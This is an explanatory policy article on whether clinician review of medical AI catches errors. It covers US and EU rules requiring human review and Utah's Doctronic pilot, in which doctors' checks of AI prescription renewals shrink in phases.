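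Other results are less discouraging. In the Madrid simulation, physicians using the assistant were not significantly more or less accurate than the assistant alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference either way. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists using AI (not a language model) detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading by two radiologists, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. A radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis may mean reconsidering the whole case.

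The argument against overruling the model is strongest when the doctor and the model have the same information, as in a vignette. It is weaker in a clinic, where the doctor may have felt a lump or noticed that the patient was confused. A hospital could therefore ask doctors who overrule the model to name the fact behind their decision, and send the case to a second doctor if they can't. To test this policy, researchers would have to give doctors relevant information that the model lacks, then compare the doctors' final decisions with the model's.

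## Laws that call for human review, and a Utah programme that reduces it

In experiments, doctors accept some of a model's wrong advice and reject some of its right advice. Several laws still rely on a professional's review to protect patients, and most of them do not require anyone to check whether the review catches errors. Utah is instead testing a policy under which doctors would check a shrinking share of a model's prescription renewals if the early results are good.

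### Five rules on human review

| Rule | Start date | What it asks for | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | A notice on AI-written clinical messages, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them | None |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates | None |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve AI-written treatment plans | None |
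| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | The design must allow effective oversight, but there is no minimum catch rate |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support | Revised January 2026 | Clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation | None on whether they do so or catch errors |

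California requires clinics to tell patients when AI generated a message and how to reach a human. A clinic can omit this notice once a provider has read the message, however quickly, so patients get no warning when they are relying on the provider's check. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and in California their patients would have received those messages without the notice.

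The Texas law requires human review when practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and refers them to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether the review requirement covers an ambient scribe that only writes up what the doctor said. Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must also tell their patients.

Illinois goes further by forbidding some uses of AI even if a person reviews them. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and remains fully responsible for any AI output used in their work. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation. Therabot replied to users immediately and staff read the messages later, so a company that offered therapy this way would probably break the law.

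Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring review that works. As Atiku and colleagues explain, the people who oversee a high-risk system must understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet all these conditions without ever measuring how many errors its staff catch.

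Under the Act, software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients and public bodies' decisions about who can receive health services. A scribe is not high-risk merely because it writes clinical text. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

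The FDA guidance explains when decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This condition applies to the product, so software can meet it even if clinicians never review anything. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning still accepted 30% of its wrong diagnoses. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, which excludes chatbots that deal directly with patients.

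### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic, a US company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, has offered automated prescription renewals to Utah residents since January 2026. Patients pay $4 per renewal. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

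The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lists 192 medicines in nine classes, ranging from vitamins and laxatives to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

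The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software can send it to a pharmacy. It escalates the case to a doctor if:

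- Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex
- the information conflicts
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor

If the software cannot read the label or match the patient's name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of escalating the case. A patient about to run out of heart medicine would then have to find a doctor without help.

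More seriously, the software may lack the information that should trigger escalation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated without symptoms could answer every question honestly and still receive an unsafe renewal.

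### How review shrinks

The agreement divides the programme into three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The first phase is longer than the agreement suggests. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete at least 250 renewals in each of the nine drug classes before it can leave phase one, which makes at least 2,250 renewals in total.

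Accounts of phase two also differ. The company plans to sample 10% of cases in that phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the agreement provides for a review of every case. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials also wrote that a clinician would review renewals soon after the system issued them. A 10% sample would leave nine in ten renewals unchecked at a much earlier stage.

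The programme is far from that point. It received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah radio station KUER. At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take almost three years, even if patients requested drugs from all nine classes equally. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

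The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. Officials say Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the programme can tell what result would keep doctors reviewing the AI's decisions.

### What the results show

In May 2026, Utah published results for the programme's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. The doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

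Doctronic also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were found appropriate by at least one of two doctors. The second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had objected, and sided with the AI in about two thirds of those cases. The procedure can therefore overturn the first doctor's objections but cannot correct mistaken approvals.

Doctors can also agree with the AI at a high rate while checking poorly. Suppose 90 of 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong, and doctors notice 30 of them and approve everything else. They would agree with the AI 97% of the time, yet approve 60 wrong renewals.

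The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But in phase one the doctors review renewals that the AI has already proposed, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The comparison would be good evidence if the doctors had decided before seeing the AI's recommendation.

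In the September data, both doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate of such disagreements was above 2%. Doctors caught these cases before they reached the pharmacy, which supports keeping the review at this stage. The AI did not complete the other 1,700 or so requests, which also needs explaining because it recommended renewal in 72% of the earlier cases. Some patients may have abandoned their requests or asked for drugs that were not on the list.

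Doctronic says the programme has caused no adverse events. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state had received no reports of serious incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone might deliberately exploit.

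Doctronic's own doctors produced the agreement figures. Ten volunteer clinicians have begun checking them for the state, which makes the evidence more independent. But a few hundred renewals are too few to rule out rare harm, and a check of records can miss patients who became ill later and never told the company.

### Changes for patient records and riskier drugs

Utah considered requiring Doctronic to see a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, rejected a strict requirement. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

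The office compared the programme with ordinary practice, in which clinicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule could exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Patients who stop taking medicine because they cannot get a renewal may also come to harm.

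These are good reasons to compare the AI with real renewals instead of ideal ones. But the office admitted that the comparison is incomplete, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that long-term records matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's service covers.

Several medicines on the drug list need routine laboratory monitoring, although the memorandum's main argument against a strict rule is that the list already excludes such medicines. Nonalgorithmic points out that patients who take levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid or sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure need blood tests. The memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list.

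The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate any "yes"; require current laboratory results and regular doctor visits |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Ban automatic renewal of short courses; require doctor visits for long-term prednisone |
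| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor visit at day 90 |

The bleeding questions are clarification prompts with a fixed escalation rule. The proposals were inconsistent across similar drugs. Ticagrelor, which also reduces clotting, stayed on the list without the extra questions, as did several diuretics that can disturb the body's salts.

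The slides for the medical board list the removal of one drug, clearer procedures for certain others and better requirements for records. They do not name the removed drug or give the final wording, so it is unclear how much of the May proposal took effect.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The doctor who signs an ordinary prescription is responsible for it. Patients can complain to the licensing board or sue, and the doctor's insurer can pay damages. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves the patient's right to sue the company and requires the company to protect the two state offices involved from claims.

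However, the agreement weakens professional discipline. The state's licensing division promised not to act against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient. Patients therefore get less protection than usual from having a doctor's name on the prescription.

Doctronic's terms of service also made legal claims harder to pursue. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

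The state's slides list updated terms among the changes to the programme. But in a critique published on 31 August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The agreement also frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. The company must log the AI's decisions, but a patient who cannot obtain the log may struggle to prove what went wrong.

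Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Insurance pays only if someone is liable, and Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor.

### The case against relying on clinicians

In their May 2026 article in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians, who already work at the limits of their time and attention, must care for patients and also detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. This in effect makes them the final guarantors of safety.

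A law that requires only a doctor's signature lets the developer blame the doctor for errors without giving the doctor time to check for them. The evidence on missed errors in drafted replies and signed notes supports this. So does Atiku and colleagues' idea of oversight asymmetry, since holding a reviewer responsible helps patients only if the reviewer can check the output.

But overworked reviewers still catch some errors, including the 13 renewals in Utah. The critique is a strong reason to hold developers accountable for their systems and give reviewers more time, but a weaker reason to remove the doctor, particularly while nobody knows whether the developer will be liable instead.

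### The case for a named, accountable clinician

In an April letter signed by 11 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme. The members had learned of the programme only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board.

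The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, adds that a refill request can reveal a worsening illness. For example, a patient who asks for an inhaler early may have uncontrolled asthma. A doctor who notices this can change the treatment, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to do. The college wants clear lines of responsibility before any reduction in review, and independent evidence that the system does not miss clinically important problems.

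Accountability also helps when doctors miss some errors. A doctor who may lose their licence has a reason to refuse an unsafe workload or report a faulty product, and patients know whom to contact. But the college warns in its letter that automation bias makes doctors trust algorithms too much. This weakens its own position, because the same bias would affect the doctors whose review it wants to keep.

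### The case for letting performance decide

Supporters of staged reduction point out that doctors' time is scarce. A doctor who spends a minute approving a vitamin D refill that the AI almost never gets wrong has one less minute for other patients. Reviewing a very accurate system can even add errors, as the residual-error formula showed. Unlike the California, Texas and Illinois laws, staged reduction also requires the developer to collect evidence. If the results are poor, the state can change or cancel the programme.

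This is the most convincing of the three positions in principle, but Utah's plan does not yet meet its requirements. The number of renewals is too small to reliably detect rare, serious errors. If the AI made one such error in every 500 renewals, 250 renewals would have a 61% chance of containing none (0.998²⁵⁰). The drug classes also group drugs with very different risks. Aspirin and apixaban are in the same class, so safe aspirin renewals could help justify less checking of apixaban.

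Monitoring in phase three would also be weak. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a monthly sample of 50 to 100 would include at least one wrong renewal only about 40% to 63% of the time.

The system may also change after doctors have tested it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the changed system. Mello calls this "scope creep", where a vendor makes significant changes after approval without the scrutiny the original system received.

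Utah could fix much of this by planting test errors, as a clinic could with drafted replies. Staff could submit dangerous requests from simulated patients, such as a request for a blood thinner from someone who reports black stools, and count how many the AI escalated and how many of the rest the doctors caught. The state could publish a pass mark for each drug in advance, set it higher for drugs that can kill, and return to full review after any major change to the software. Doctors might then review almost no vitamin refills but every apixaban refill.

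*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's programme now includes pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems have signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. One long-term option in its slides is to license AI systems somewhat like doctors, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the refill programme. The state has since described an advisory group that includes clinicians, who could help decide which errors are serious enough to stop a system from advancing.
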